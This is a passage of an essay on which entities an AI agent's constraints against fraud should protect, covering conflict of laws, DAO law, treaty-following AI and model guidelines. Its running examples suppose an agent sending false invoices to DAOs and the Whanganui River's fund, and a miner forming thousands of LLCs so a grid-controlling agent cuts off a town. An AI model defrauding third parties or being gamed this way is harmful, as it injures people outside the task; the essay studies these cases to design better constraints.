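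Treaties on conflict of laws often leave out these questions too. The Hague convention of 2019 on foreign judgments, reproduced in the UK government's *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2024), excludes "the status and legal capacity of natural persons" from its scope, as well as disputes about the validity or dissolution of legal persons.

### The Hague convention of 1956

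The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), an intergovernmental organization that drafts treaties on conflict of laws, once tried to settle the question for companies. Under its 1956 *Convention concerning the recognition of the legal personality of foreign companies*, a company, association or foundation that became a legal person in one member state would automatically be one in the others. It had to have completed the registration or publication formalities in the state of its registered office, and that state's law had to allow it to sue, own property and make contracts.

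An association that had become a legal person without registration, as a Swiss association can, would also qualify under the convention if it had followed the law that governed it. Groups that were not persons under their home law would keep whatever position that law gave them, such as a right to sue, but could not claim to be persons abroad, even if they met all the conditions that another member state set for its own associations.

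The difficulty was that Article 2 let a state that followed the real seat theory refuse to recognize a company whose central administration was on its own territory or in another state that followed the theory. Belgium and France both took the real seat into account at the time, so both could have refused to recognize a Dutch company managed from Paris, while states that followed the incorporation theory would have had to recognize it. A company could avoid a refusal by moving its administration, within a reasonable time, to a country that did not consider the real seat.

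The convention needed five ratifications to take effect, but the status table on HCCH's *Convention of 1 June 1956 concerning the recognition of the legal personality* lists only three, by the Netherlands in 1959, Belgium in 1962 and France in 1963. Luxembourg and Spain signed but did not ratify. An appeal court in Paris nevertheless applied article 2 of the convention in the 1960s, in a case about the Ottoman Bank. The six founding members of the European Economic Community signed a similar convention in 1968, but it never took effect either, because the Netherlands did not ratify it.

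The convention failed to get the ratifications it needed, probably because it offered states little. Those that followed the incorporation theory already recognized foreign companies without a treaty, and those that followed the real seat theory could still refuse recognition in most of the cases where refusal mattered to them. Article 8 also contained a public policy exception, and article 9 let each state limit the categories of organization it would recognize.

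### UNCITRAL's draft model law on DAOs

The draft model law that UNCITRAL published in May 2026 would instead require states to agree only on what a DAO can do across borders once it meets certain conditions. They would not have to agree on how a DAO comes into existence or what legal form it takes. A consultant, Mariana de la Roche Wills, prepared the draft with several other experts.

A DAO must have founding documents that set out its purpose and how it makes decisions. If the documents are in code, it must also publish a description in ordinary language. An outsider must be able to check whether a decision followed the DAO's rules and find out where to send legal papers. The DAO must also either exist under some state's law or show "sufficient organizational continuity and legal accountability" through its own governance.

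Under article 10, a DAO that meets these conditions could make contracts, hold assets separately from its members and go to court in its own name, whether or not its home state calls it a legal person. These powers are close to what matters for a constraint against taking money, because the DAO could own the money and sue to get it back.

Article 24 requires adopting states to recognize such a DAO unless this would violate their public policy. Article 25 adds other grounds for refusal, including that the founders set up the DAO mainly to evade the recognizing state's mandatory rules. Whoever opposes recognition has to prove the ground for refusal. Article 4 covers people who notice a defect and say nothing. For example, if an AI agent detected that a DAO had not published its rules but sent it an invoice without pointing this out, the agent's deployer could not later rely on the missing rules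 to avoid obligations arising from the transaction.

Parts of the draft need more work. It defines a member as "a person who holds governance rights" but does not define "person", so it is unclear whether an AI agent that holds voting tokens is a member. Article 8 describes the definition of a DAO as requiring governance to run on a blockchain or similar technology, but the definition contains no such requirement. An unregistered DAO would count as associated with the state whose courts have jurisdiction over disputes about it, which brings back the original problem for a DAO with members in six countries.

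In practice, the draft would give DAOs legal recognition, although UNCITRAL's secretariat wrote in its note to the Commission that a model law would be a way to stabilize expectations across borders, not a mechanism for recognizing DAOs. Once a state adopted the draft, an unregistered DAO that previously had no legal existence of its own could own property and sue there. The secretariat left open for discussion the conditions for recognition, the public policy exception, and whether the text should be a model law or only a legislative guide.

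The Commission considered the subject at its session in New York from June 29 to July 10, 2026. The International and Comparative Law Research Center, a Russian institute that attended as an observer, reported in its *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026) that the members agreed states should discuss DAOs early, before their laws drift apart. But the working groups were busy, and the Commission decided to return to DAOs and the draft after finishing other digital projects. UNCITRAL's July 13 press release is consistent with this account, since it lists digital payments and automated contracting among its future work, but not DAOs. The draft therefore has no official standing for now, although any state could copy from it.

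### Treaty-following AI

States could also agree on rules that AI agents follow directly. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose agents that carry out their principals' instructions but refuse to violate a particular treaty. Before acting, such an agent would identify the relevant treaty terms, work through their plausible meanings and, if the treaty provides for it, consult the rulings of an arbitral body. It would refuse to act if the risk of a breach was above an agreed level.

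The main purpose is to let states trust each other's promises. Two governments might agree that their agents will not attack each other's critical infrastructure, but each would want assurance that the other could not simply order its agents to do so. Maas and Olasunkanmi do not discuss whom the agents' prohibitions should protect. They do argue that treaties could provide a minimum standard that many countries accept, because states' consent gives a treaty more political legitimacy than rules written by an AI company or a single state. That legitimacy is also the best argument for a shared protected class.

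A treaty of this kind could contain an article on who counts as a person. Maas and Olasunkanmi expect AI agents' ability to search long texts to allow far more detailed treaties than today's, so an annex could list the types of organization each member state recognizes. They also suggest that binding agents to treaties might reduce conflict-of-laws problems when agents' actions fall under several countries' laws. Nobody has worked out either idea for the protected class.

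The proposal does not yet help much with the false invoices. It focuses on agents that states deploy and on new treaties written for AI, and leaves private companies' agents and existing human-rights treaties for later work. The treaty would cover the German firm's agent only if it applied to all agents operating from a member state's territory, an option Maas and Olasunkanmi mention but do not adopt.

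Reservations, which let states opt out of particular treaty provisions, are a further problem. Maas and Olasunkanmi think the agents can handle them as long as each knows which version of the treaty binds its own state. That may work for arms control. But if Germany accepted the article on DAOs and France did not, a German agent would have to be honest with a DAO that a French agent could cheat, and the protected class would again depend on the deployer's country.

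*Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies a technical gap in the proposal, which assumes that an AI system can reflect on legal questions and decide to refuse an illegal action. This objection is weaker here because applying a list of protected organizations would take less legal judgment than applying most treaty provisions.

### One permissive state, one restrictive state

Without a treaty, a designer could combine existing laws mechanically, through the any-system rule (a person anywhere) or the every-system rule (a person everywhere). Let S be the set of legal systems that the designer includes. The two classes are then a union and an intersection:

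Any(t) = ⋃ P(J,t) and Every(t) = ⋂ P(J,t), for all J in S.

An AI system's prohibitions could protect everyone whom at least one legal system counts as a person, or only those whom every legal system counts. Under the first standard, one state can enlarge the protected class by starting to count a being that no other state does. Under the second, one state can shrink the class by ceasing to count a being, even if all the others still protect it.

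The table shows this for three states, A, B and C. In it, h stands for most human beings, m for members of a minority, c for companies, r for rivers and s for AI systems.

| Time | State A | State B | State C | Any-system class | Every-system class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Starting point | h, m, c, r | h, m, c | h, m, c | h, m, c, r | h, m, c |
| 2. A makes AI systems persons | h, m, c, r, s | h, m, c | h, m, c | h, m, c, r, s | h, m, c |
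| 3. C withdraws the minority's status | h, m, c, r, s | h, m, c | h, c | h, m, c, r, s | h, c |

Under the any-system rule, a vote in A at time 2 requires agents everywhere to protect AI systems. Under the every-system rule, C's persecution of a minority at time 3 removes that minority from the class of persons worldwide. An agent in A could then defraud members of the minority there, even though A's own law still protects them.

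Reversing these changes is much harder. B could not remove AI systems from the any-system class by banning AI personhood, because A would still count them as persons. A could not restore the minority to the every-system class either, because only C can do that.

For fraud, the any-system rule only requires the agent to be honest with a few more entities. Where interests conflict, the problem of the embryos and the ventilator arises again on a larger scale. If the rule counted anyone whom some state's law treats as a person for any purpose, Alabama's ruling could bind an agent in a Berlin hospital. The rule is also open to manipulation, because a state with cheap registration could add thousands of entities.

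The every-system rule suits those who think an AI system should have only the duties that all governments accept, but it gives the worst government a veto. Under this rule, Iraq's 1990 decree, which the House of Lords later refused to apply, would have ended Kuwait Airways' protection as a person worldwide.

### A threshold for organizations and a floor for human beings

A designer could also set a threshold between these extremes. Let n(x,t) be the number of legal systems in S that count x as a person at time t. The AI system protects x if n(x,t) ≥ k. The any-system rule sets k = 1, and the every-system rule sets k to the number of systems in S. With k = 2, the protected class in the table stays at h, m and c throughout, because only A counts AI systems as persons, and A and B still count the minority after C stops. One state's decision changes n by at most one, so it can change the result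 only if n was k or k − 1 before the decision.

This assumes that states decide independently, but they mostly do not for ordinary companies, because a country that follows the incorporation theory accepts whatever companies another country registers. A new legal form in the Marshall Islands could therefore pass a high threshold almost at once, while a river newly granted legal personhood would not. The threshold limits a single state's influence mainly where countries have no general rule for recognizing each other's legal persons.

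Counting legal systems also requires deciding which ones should count and how much weight each should get. If the 50 American states count separately, they outweigh the European Union's 27 members. If only countries count, Nauru has the same weight as India. No author has proposed a threshold for AI constraints, and any number would be somewhat arbitrary.

A threshold is also the wrong way to protect human beings. Many legal systems allowed slavery in 1772, and Somerset's protection should not have depended on whether they were a majority. The threshold therefore needs the same unconditional floor for human beings as the creation rule. If H is the set of all human beings, the mixed rule now protects x if

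x ∈ H or n(x,t) ≥ k.

No state can remove anyone from H by changing its law, because the first condition does not refer to any legal system or date. In this respect the floor is stronger than the covenant, which depends on states joining it and applying it in good faith.

The designer still has to say when a human being begins. The least controversial choice is birth, since even states that disagree about abortion accept that a newborn is a person. Embryos would then be protected only if enough legal systems counted them as persons. Like any definition of "human being", this one is not neutral.

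### The false invoices under a shared standard

The floor protects the refugee, but under the every-system rule the refugee would lose that protection if any government stopped keeping its law in line with the covenant.

The Marshall Islands DAO would pass almost any reasonable threshold, since most countries recognize foreign companies. A rule requiring recognition by every legal system would protect it only if none refused, which an agent could hardly confirm. Even if the Hague convention had taken effect, it would have helped only if the Marshall Islands had joined.

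The any-system rule gives a clear answer for the Whanganui River, because New Zealand counts it as a person. A threshold gives no clear answer, because courts in most countries have never faced such a claimant. An English court would probably accept the river, but nobody can say how many others would. Neither the Hague convention nor the draft model law would cover a river, so the agent would have to fall back on the people behind the fund.

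The unregistered DAO would gain most from the draft model law. If it published its rules in plain language and gave an address for legal papers, it could own its money in every state that adopted the draft, without registering anywhere. No state has adopted it yet. A developer could copy the draft's conditions into an AI constraint today, but the protection would then depend on how the DAO works, not on any agreement between states.

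## Defining the protected class without reference to legal status

A developer who copied the conditions of UNCITRAL's draft into a constraint would protect a DAO because of how it works, whatever a legal system calls it. The status-free rule goes further and protects anything that passes a test that mentions no legal system, such as whether it is a human being or whether it has interests of its own. Companies, DAOs and rivers normally fail such a test. An agent still may not cheat them, because the money, work or water at stake matters to human beings, who pass it. Legal personhood is then at most evidence that such people could be harmed. For example, a company's entry in a register suggests that it has owners, staff and creditors whom a fraud would hurt.

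No author has defended this rule as an answer to the question of which country's law should apply. But philosophers have long defended the distinction behind it, and the guidelines OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their models come close to it.

### Moral status and legal personhood

A being has moral status if others can owe it something for its own sake. Philosophers call such a being a moral patient. Smashing a chair may wrong its owner, but not the chair. Not all moral patients have been legal persons. Virginia law treated James Somerset as property, though he could suffer and make plans like anyone else. Conversely, a shell company with no staff can sue in most of the world, though nothing can go well or badly for it apart from its effects on people.

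The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1974 that only beings with interests can have rights, because a right protects its holder's good and a mere thing has no good of its own. Kurki's view that a river's personhood is a useful fiction rests on a similar requirement. A designer who agrees can leave the river out of the protected class and directly protect the beings whose interests the fiction serves.

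Others think this requirement defines interests too narrowly. Christopher Stone, the American lawyer who proposed legal rights for natural objects in 1972, thought it easier to tell when a lawn needs water than whether the United States wants to appeal a judgment. The philosopher Paul Taylor argued in 1986 that every living organism has a good of its own, whether or not it can feel anything. Stone's argument would include a river in the protected class, while Taylor's would include the eels and reeds in it but not the river. A designer who writes "all beings with interests" into a constraint still has to choose between theories of what an interest is.

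Organizations raise a separate doubt because some seem to have minds of their own. Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that a company can reach judgments that most of its members reject, for example when a board votes separately on each premise of a decision. They concluded that such a company is an agent in its own right. But they held that a company's rights should depend on what serves individual people, so being an agent does not by itself place a company in the protected class.

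A being can be protected without being made a legal person. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the law protects animals by imposing duties on humans. A constraint would likewise protect beings by restricting the AI system.

### Finding the people behind an organization

Let A(a) be everyone whose interests the act a would set back. The agent must not do a if a takes money by deception and T(y) is true for at least one y in A(a). The formula has no variable for a legal system J or a date t. The agent also doesn't have to identify anyone, since it is enough that somebody would lose.

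The constraint has to apply however small each loss is. If a company with three million shareholders pays a false invoice for $9,000, each shareholder loses about a third of a cent. An agent that considered each loss separately might conclude that it had harmed nobody.

An agent that considers the company's owners instead of the company itself may also start to judge them. It could reason that they are rich and that a hospital would make better use of the money. A constraint based on legal ownership mostly prevents this argument, because the money belongs to the company regardless of who deserves it. A constraint that doesn't refer to legal status needs an explicit clause stating that a gain to one person never cancels a loss to another.

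The status-free rule departs furthest from company law on consent. In the early 1980s the English Court of Appeal considered a case in which two men who owned and ran a group of companies had allegedly spent the companies' money on themselves. The court held that they could be guilty of stealing from their own companies, even though they were the owners and so had consented to any such spending. Under the status-free rule, the victims would be unpaid suppliers, employees or the tax authority. If the companies owed nothing to anyone, there would be no victim. That seems acceptable for a constraint against fraud, but it means the constraint would sometimes permit what the criminal law forbids.

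### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI reorganized it on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The new edition groups its rules under five values, starting with being faithful to what people intend and ending with care. Care includes attending to "the circumstances of those affected", according to Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

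The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) that OpenAI wants its models to consider the people who appear in a task and those who use or rely on the results, as well as the user. The clerk who receives a false invoice fits this description, whatever the legal status of the clerk's employer. Models also need explicit and specific permission for side effects that would harm others beyond what social norms allow.

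OpenAI's Model Spec gives each rule a level of authority. Nothing in a conversation can override a root-level rule, but a user can lift a user-level rule by explicit instruction. The new edition moved the rule on side effects from root to user level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets this but reports an assessment that it changes little in practice, given what users could already do. The rule is not an AI constraint in the sense used here, because a constraint has to hold whatever the user says.

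Law provides a firmer barrier. Mowshowitz found that OpenAI's explanation of the root level now puts more emphasis on preventing violations of "applicable laws", which would normally cover fraud, but the phrase doesn't specify which laws apply. An earlier edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), said that legal constraints could vary with context, for instance with "the jurisdictions where the developer and user are located". Its examples did not include the location of the person affected. In the running example, the German firm is the "developer", OpenAI's term for a business that builds on its models. For the false application to the Whanganui River's fund, the two listed factors would therefore point to Germany and England, although the money would be lost in New Zealand.

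The 2025 edition defined "developer", "user", "tool" and "token", but not "person" or "third party". Its most basic commitments, which Mowshowitz found unchanged in 2026, concern human safety and human rights. They fit a test of being human better than a test of legal personhood, although OpenAI does not present them as a definition of whom its models can wrong.

The 2026 edition also requires models to treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a simulation, unless someone explicitly instructs them otherwise. This rule matters for any constraint that depends on real people being affected, because an agent might decide that a customer is only part of a test and that cheating them would hurt nobody.

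### Anthropic's constitution

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have. Under it, Claude should "basically never lie or actively deceive anyone it interacts with". "Anyone" applies regardless of legal status, so it includes an employee of an unregistered DAO as well as an employee of a bank. This rule against lying is not one of the document's few absolute prohibitions, but Anthropic describes it as close to one.

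The constitution also covers people Claude does not work for. In a negotiation, for instance, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. The standards of good professional conduct include not harming or deceiving third parties on behalf of whoever instructs Claude. Both provisions would rule out the false invoices.

Law has a limited role in the document. Anthropic lists the rule of law among many values that Claude should weigh, and expects Claude to follow relevant laws as a good professional would. It also wants Claude's conscience to serve as a backstop if the law permits, or is changed to permit, something terrible. This is close to treating legal status only as evidence, since a law that removed a minority's legal personhood would not settle how Claude should treat its members.

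Anthropic's list of values also includes the welfare of "any non-human moral patients", so it covers more than human beings. The company leaves open whether Claude is such a patient. *Anthropic Unveils New Constitution for Claude Emphasizing Understanding Over Rule Following* reports that the company wants neither to overstate that possibility nor to dismiss it.

Neither company has published a rule on which country's law determines who is a person, or on whether an organization can be a victim apart from the people in it. Anthropic's much shorter 2023 constitution relied more openly on outside standards, taking principles from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, according to the law review essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*. *Examining Constitutional AI*, by Skeadas, Levine and colleagues, recommends that Anthropic cite human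 rights law in the current document, including the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. That would strengthen the protection of human beings but would not settle the status of embryos, animals or AI systems.

### Applying the test to the false invoices

The false invoice would do the same damage to both DAOs, which differ only in registration. The status-free rule forbids both frauds for the same reason. Its supporters count this as a strength, because a certificate filed in the Marshall Islands doesn't affect how much the members lose. Registration still matters for other purposes, such as determining who has to pay the DAO's debts.

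The refugee passes the test without papers because they are a human being. In the river's case, the agent would take money from a fund that other groups compete for, so an honest applicant might miss out on a grant. People who depend on the river's health would also lose.

### An organization with nobody behind it

The rule is harder to apply when the agent can't find any people. Suppose two DAOs own all of each other's voting tokens, their founders have left, and the software still holds $2 million. An agent that tried to trace the owners would go from one DAO to the other indefinitely. The law would be easier to apply, because a DAO registered in the Marshall Islands remains a legal person until the registrar dissolves it.

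People may still lose out if the money is taken. Traders may rely on the software, someone may have a claim against it, and in many countries property without an owner goes to the state. Since a dishonest user could easily say that an organization has no people behind it, the agent should assume that it does unless it has good evidence otherwise. If there is nobody, a supporter of the human-being test can accept that taking the money wrongs no one.

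Supporters of the interests test must also consider whether an AI system that manages the DAO has interests of its own. If it does, the status-free rule would protect it before any country has made an AI system a person. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has proposed taking precautions for any being that has a realistic, evidence-based chance of being sentient. Applying this proposal to a constraint against fraud would add little burden, because the agent would only have to be honest with one more counterparty.

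A broader prohibition would rule out many more tasks. If "never harm a person" covered every sentient animal, an agent could not organize deliveries for a slaughterhouse or order mousetraps. The 2025 Model Spec told models to default to inaction when two root-level principles conflict, but that would not help with a forced choice like the one between the embryos and the ventilator. A designer who extends the class to more beings therefore has to forbid fewer kinds of action.

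### A river that is an ancestor

The Whanganui tribes regard the river as an ancestor, not as a resource that belongs to them, and the 2017 act includes their saying "I am the River and the River is me". To them, an agent that defrauds the river's fund has wronged the river. A constraint that protects the river only through the people who use it reaches the right result, but for a reason the tribes would reject.

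The difference can affect the result too. Suppose a group from a riverside town gets a grant from the river's money by falsely promising to restore a wetland, then spends it on a community hall. The river has lost the money, but many of the people through whom the constraint protects it are better off. The clause against cancelling losses with gains helps here, because anyone who wanted the wetland has still lost something. People also have an interest in seeing their obligations to an ancestor respected, and the fraud harms that interest even if they enjoy the hall.

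This reply makes the river's protection depend on what living people care about. If everyone along the river stopped caring about it, the status-free rule would no longer protect it for its own sake, while New Zealand law would still treat it as a person. Someone who believes that the river has a life of its own will think the rule is mistaken. A designer could add rivers to T, but would then be taking a position on a religious and philosophical question, and it would be the opposite of the position implied by a human-being test.

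### A charity for people not yet born

A charity might hold money for scholarships reserved for children born after 2040. If the protected class contains only people alive today, the agent could take the money without wronging any beneficiary. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it injures a child a hundred years later. The child did not exist when the person left the glass, but the injury is just as real. A(a) should therefore include anyone whom the act will harm, whenever they live. Legal systems sometimes protect such people through a representative. English courts, for example, can approve changes to a trust on behalf of beneficiaries who are not yet born.

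Parfit also described a harder problem, which philosophers call the non-identity problem. Suppose the charity will pay for fertility treatment instead of scholarships. If the agent takes the money, some children will never exist, and others may exist who would not have been born otherwise. The theft makes none of these future children worse off, because without it they would not have been born. The constraint would still apply, because the would-be parents and any living donors who gave the money for this purpose lose something. If the donors were dead and the parents not yet born, the designer would need a principle that counts a worse future as a loss even when no particular person suffers it. A rule based on legal status avoids the problem by protecting the charity itself.

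### Who should choose the test

The main objection to the status-free rule, drawn from the legitimacy argument for law, is that developers would be settling questions that legislatures should settle, such as whether an octopus or a river can be wronged. OpenAI has a similar worry about its own role. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of society's good would put the company in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

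The Whanganui River is a good example for the objectors. The tribes began petitioning Parliament in the nineteenth century, signed a settlement with the Crown in 2014, and waited three more years for the act that made the river a legal person. A developer whose test excluded rivers would override that settlement within its own products, probably without knowing about it.

Supporters reply that choosing a legal system is also a choice of values. A designer knows that choosing Utah's law excludes rivers and that choosing Alabama's includes some embryos. Even a neutral-looking connecting factor, such as the developer's location, has predictable effects, since it so often leads to California law. History also supports the reply, because a designer in 1772 who deferred to Virginia's law would have been taking a position on slavery.

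The reply is right that no option is neutral, but the options differ in how much the developer decides. A developer who chooses the law of the place of harm makes one general choice and leaves the individual answers to institutions that voters can influence, at least in democracies. A developer who writes the test chooses every answer directly. Developers could reduce this difference by letting the public help write the test. Kolt and colleagues mention projects that have drawn principles for AI systems from public deliberation. So far these have been experiments, and a panel from one country would have no authority over people in another.

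The objection is also much weaker against a test limited to human beings than against one that covers all beings with interests. Nearly every state has accepted in human rights treaties that all human beings are persons, so a developer who adopts the narrower test imposes little of its own morality on anyone, except at the boundary before birth. The law could then add other entities to the protected class but could not remove any human being from it. This fits the view of Kolt and colleagues that law should serve as a "lower bound" that other approaches to AI design can build on. The agent would protect every human being regardless of legal status, and would also protect the Whanganui River because New Zealand made it a person. But the developer would still have to choose a legal system, at least for the entities that only the law protects.

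## Whether choosing where to register can defeat the constraint

A developer who lets the law add entities to the protected class gives outsiders some influence over which entities it includes, because founders decide where to register a company and deployers decide where to run an AI agent. Companies and investors have long practised forum shopping, which means choosing the court or legal system that gives them the best result.

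There are four ways someone could try to manipulate who counts as a person under an AI constraint. Someone could register an entity so that the constraint protects it, or register thousands to obstruct an AI system. A dishonest deployer could move the agent or the dispute to a place where the victim is not a person. A competitor could arrange for the victim to lose its legal status. No author has studied these moves as attacks on AI constraints, so the law on companies and investors is only an analogy.

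### Registering to gain protection

The unregistered DAO in the running example could become an LLC in Wyoming for $100, plus at least $60 a year. Delaware charges $110 to form an LLC, while New Mexico charges $50 and requires no annual report. The constraint would protect the DAO itself from the day of the filing under the creation rule and the any-system rule, and also under the conduct rule wherever the governing law recognizes foreign companies. Under the every-system rule, it would protect the DAO only if no legal system refused to recognize it, and under the status-free rule, the filing would make no difference.

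Choosing where to register does little harm if the constraint only forbids fraud. The DAO pays $100 for protection from false invoices, and the German firm loses only the chance to cheat it. Registering also usually gains little, since the people behind an organization are persons whether or not they register it. Registration matters most for software that nobody owns, because it could give a program protection as a company that it would otherwise lack.

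### Registering many entities

In 2018 the city of Newark, Delaware, let companies that owned property vote in a referendum on borrowing money. One property manager voted once for each of 31 LLCs. The votes were legal, and the city later changed its charter to prevent a repeat. In computer science, a Sybil attack is one in which a single participant in a network poses as many.

The same trick can work on an AI system that counts persons. Suppose an agent controls a power grid during a shortage and has to cut off as few persons as possible. A town on the grid has 8,000 residents. A cryptocurrency miner nearby owns 10,000 machines and puts each one into its own LLC. The agent counts each LLC as a person, so it blacks out the town. Forming the companies in Wyoming would cost the miner $1 million, plus at least $600,000 a year to keep them. In New Mexico the miner would pay $500,000 once.

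Crawford (2026), in *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC*, advertises a service in which an AI agent guides its operator through forming an LLC in about fifteen minutes, and recommends a separate LLC for every agent.

Fees are an unreliable barrier because some legal entities can be created in large numbers at almost no cost. A DAO under the Marshall Islands act can contain several series, which are compartments with separate assets and no reporting duties of their own. Legal systems disagree about whether a series is a separate person. UNCITRAL describes a similar arrangement in Ras Al Khaimah, where some DAOs can set up subsidiary DAOs with their own assets and debts. A few friends could found a thousand Swiss associations by signing a thousand sets of statutes, although a Swiss court might treat that as an abuse of rights. A capital requirement is a stronger deterrent. Abu Dhabi's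 financial free zone requires each blockchain foundation to receive assets worth at least $25,000, so 10,000 foundations would tie up at least $250 million.

The creation, conduct, any-system and threshold rules would all count the miner's companies as persons. A status-free rule that counts human beings would count only the miner's owners. But if the constraint only forbids fraud, the attack fails under any rule, because an agent can be honest with 10,000 companies as easily as with one. A designer can therefore avoid most of the problem by writing constraints that don't require the agent to count persons.

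### Moving the agent or the dispute

The conduct rule is the only one a deployer can exploit by moving. Suppose the German firm forms a subsidiary in Utah for $59, names it as the agent's deployer and rents a server there. If the location of the deployer or the server determines the governing law, the firm can argue that Utah's ban on personhood for bodies of water governs the false application to the Whanganui River's fund. If the place of harm determines it, the firm gains nothing by moving, because the river still loses the money in New Zealand.

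An AI constraint applies before anyone sues, but moving a dispute to another court can still matter if the agent decides by predicting what a court would hold. The firm could add a clause to the grant agreement sending all disputes to a court in Salt Lake City, and the agent would then predict that court's ruling instead of a New Zealand court's. The designer can prevent this by having the agent ignore any choice of court that the victim did not make freely, or ignore all such clauses.

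Both versions fail under the creation rule and the any-system rule, because those rules do not depend on where the agent acts. Under the every-system rule, the firm does not need to move, because Utah's law already excludes the river everywhere.

### Removing a rival's status

Some DAO statutes contain conditions that a competitor could use against a DAO. A competitor who belonged to a Wyoming nonprofit association with exactly 100 members could buy out another member, leaving the association below the statutory minimum. In the Marshall Islands, any interested party can ask a court to dissolve a DAO. The court must find that a statutory ground exists, such as the loss of human control, and that further efforts would be futile. A competitor could not get a healthy DAO dissolved this way, but might succeed against one whose founders had disappeared.

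A government can defeat the constraint more easily than someone choosing where to register. In December 2021 Russia's Supreme Court ordered the dissolution of Memorial, a human rights organization that had documented Soviet repression. Under the creation rule, such a ruling removes the organization from the protected class once the ruling takes effect, even in countries that condemn it. The result is the same under the conduct rule if the governing law defers to the law of the place of incorporation. The any-system rule is no safer for an ordinary company, since other countries usually stop recognizing a company when its home state dissolves it. The every-system rule gives the weakest protection, because one unfriendly legislature can remove an entity from the protected class without dissolving it.

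However, dissolution rarely leaves money without an owner. A dissolved Delaware corporation continues to exist for three years to settle claims, and the property of a dissolved British company generally passes to the Crown, so an agent that took the money would still be taking it from somebody. The competitor gains more if the constraint protects the organization's existence or activity, because those end when the organization does.

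### Competition for company charters

*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that nearly 2.3 million businesses have registered in Delaware, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500. Most have their headquarters elsewhere and choose Delaware partly for its specialist business court and large body of decided cases. The state has a financial interest in keeping them. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) reports that more than a quarter of the state's revenue in 2005 came from companies' registrations and related taxes.

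Texas and Nevada have recently drawn some well-known companies away from Delaware. In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, worth about $56 billion, and that June Tesla's shareholders voted to move its registration to Texas. The Delaware Supreme Court restored the package in December 2025. TripAdvisor moved to Nevada after the same court rejected a challenge by shareholders, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced a move to Texas in November 2025. Delaware made it harder in March 2025 for shareholders to challenge deals with a controlling shareholder. That May, Texas let listed companies block certain lawsuits by shareholders who own less than 3 percent of the shares.

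The law professor William Cary argued in 1974 that competition among American states for incorporations was a race to the bottom, because managers choose the state and prefer weak duties to shareholders. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a badly governed company, so managers who needed capital would choose good law. Roberta Romano later called the competition the "genius" of American corporate law. The evidence is mixed. Robert Daines found that Delaware companies were worth somewhat more than comparable ones elsewhere between 1981 and 1996, but Guhan Subramanian found no such effect for larger companies from 1991 or for smaller ones after 1996.

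Even if Winter was right about investors, the argument does not carry over to AI constraints. Investors can avoid buying shares in a company from a lax state, but the town in the electricity shortage has to share a grid with the miner's LLCs. LoPucki makes a similar objection to the whole debate, which is that company law affects outsiders as well as shareholders because it determines who can control a company and what the public can find out about it.

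### Investors who chose their nationality

Investment treaties are a closer comparison, because they involve a protected class. Such a treaty protects one country's investors when they invest in another, and usually lets them take the host state to arbitration. An investor whose country has no suitable treaty can add a company from a country that has one to its chain of ownership, a practice lawyers call treaty shopping.

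In *Tokios Tokelés v. Ukraine* (2004), the claimant was a Lithuanian publishing company that was 99 percent Ukrainian-owned. It said that Ukraine's authorities had punished its Ukrainian subsidiary for publishing a book about the opposition politician Yulia Tymoshenko. Ukraine argued that the dispute was between Ukrainians and their own government. The majority of the tribunal accepted the company as Lithuanian because the treaty required only that an investor be established in Lithuania under Lithuanian law. The founders had formed the company in 1989, before the treaty existed, so they could not have been seeking its protection. The tribunal's president, Prosper Weil, dissented and resigned. The company lost on the merits in 2007.

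In *Philip Morris Asia v. Australia*, the tribunal reached the opposite result because of the timing. On April 29, 2010, Australia announced that it would require plain packaging for cigarettes. Philip Morris had held its Australian business through Switzerland, which had no investment treaty with Australia. On February 23, 2011, it transferred the business to its Hong Kong company, which could use Australia's treaty with Hong Kong. In June the Hong Kong company gave notice of a claim, and it began the arbitration on November 21, the day Australia's parliament passed the law. In December 2015 the tribunal dismissed the case as an abuse of rights because the dispute had been foreseeable when the group restructured, and the group had restructured mainly to bring the claim.

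The tribunal did not object to planning itself. In 2010 another tribunal had let Mobil rely on a Dutch holding company it had added to its Venezuelan investments, but only for disputes that arose after the change. Investors may therefore choose a registration for its protection if they do so early enough. This fits the argument for letting a DAO register to protect itself against future fraud. The miner who forms 10,000 companies during a forecast shortage seems closer to Philip Morris, which restructured when its dispute was already foreseeable.

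### LLCs without members

American company law may already let software run a company that no human being owns. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, first proposed the idea, and Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder gives it an operating agreement, the contract that contains its internal rules, under which the LLC does whatever a computer program decides.
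3. The founder transfers the program and its hardware to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves, and the LLC has no members.

The program doesn't become a legal person, but the company it controls can own property, make contracts and sue. For a constraint that protects legal persons, the result is nearly the same as if the program were one. Idaho's and Utah's bans on AI personhood would not obviously prevent this arrangement.

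Most LLC statutes specify what happens when the last member leaves. Bayern writes in Oxford Law Blogs (2019) that the uniform act that many states have copied dissolves the company after 90 days without members. New York allows 180 days or another period set in the operating agreement. Bayern treats both limits as defaults that the founder can change. The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that New York defines an LLC as an organization of "one or more persons", so a company without members is no longer an LLC. Bayern answered that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that a specific section of the same statute lets an LLC survive for a time without members.

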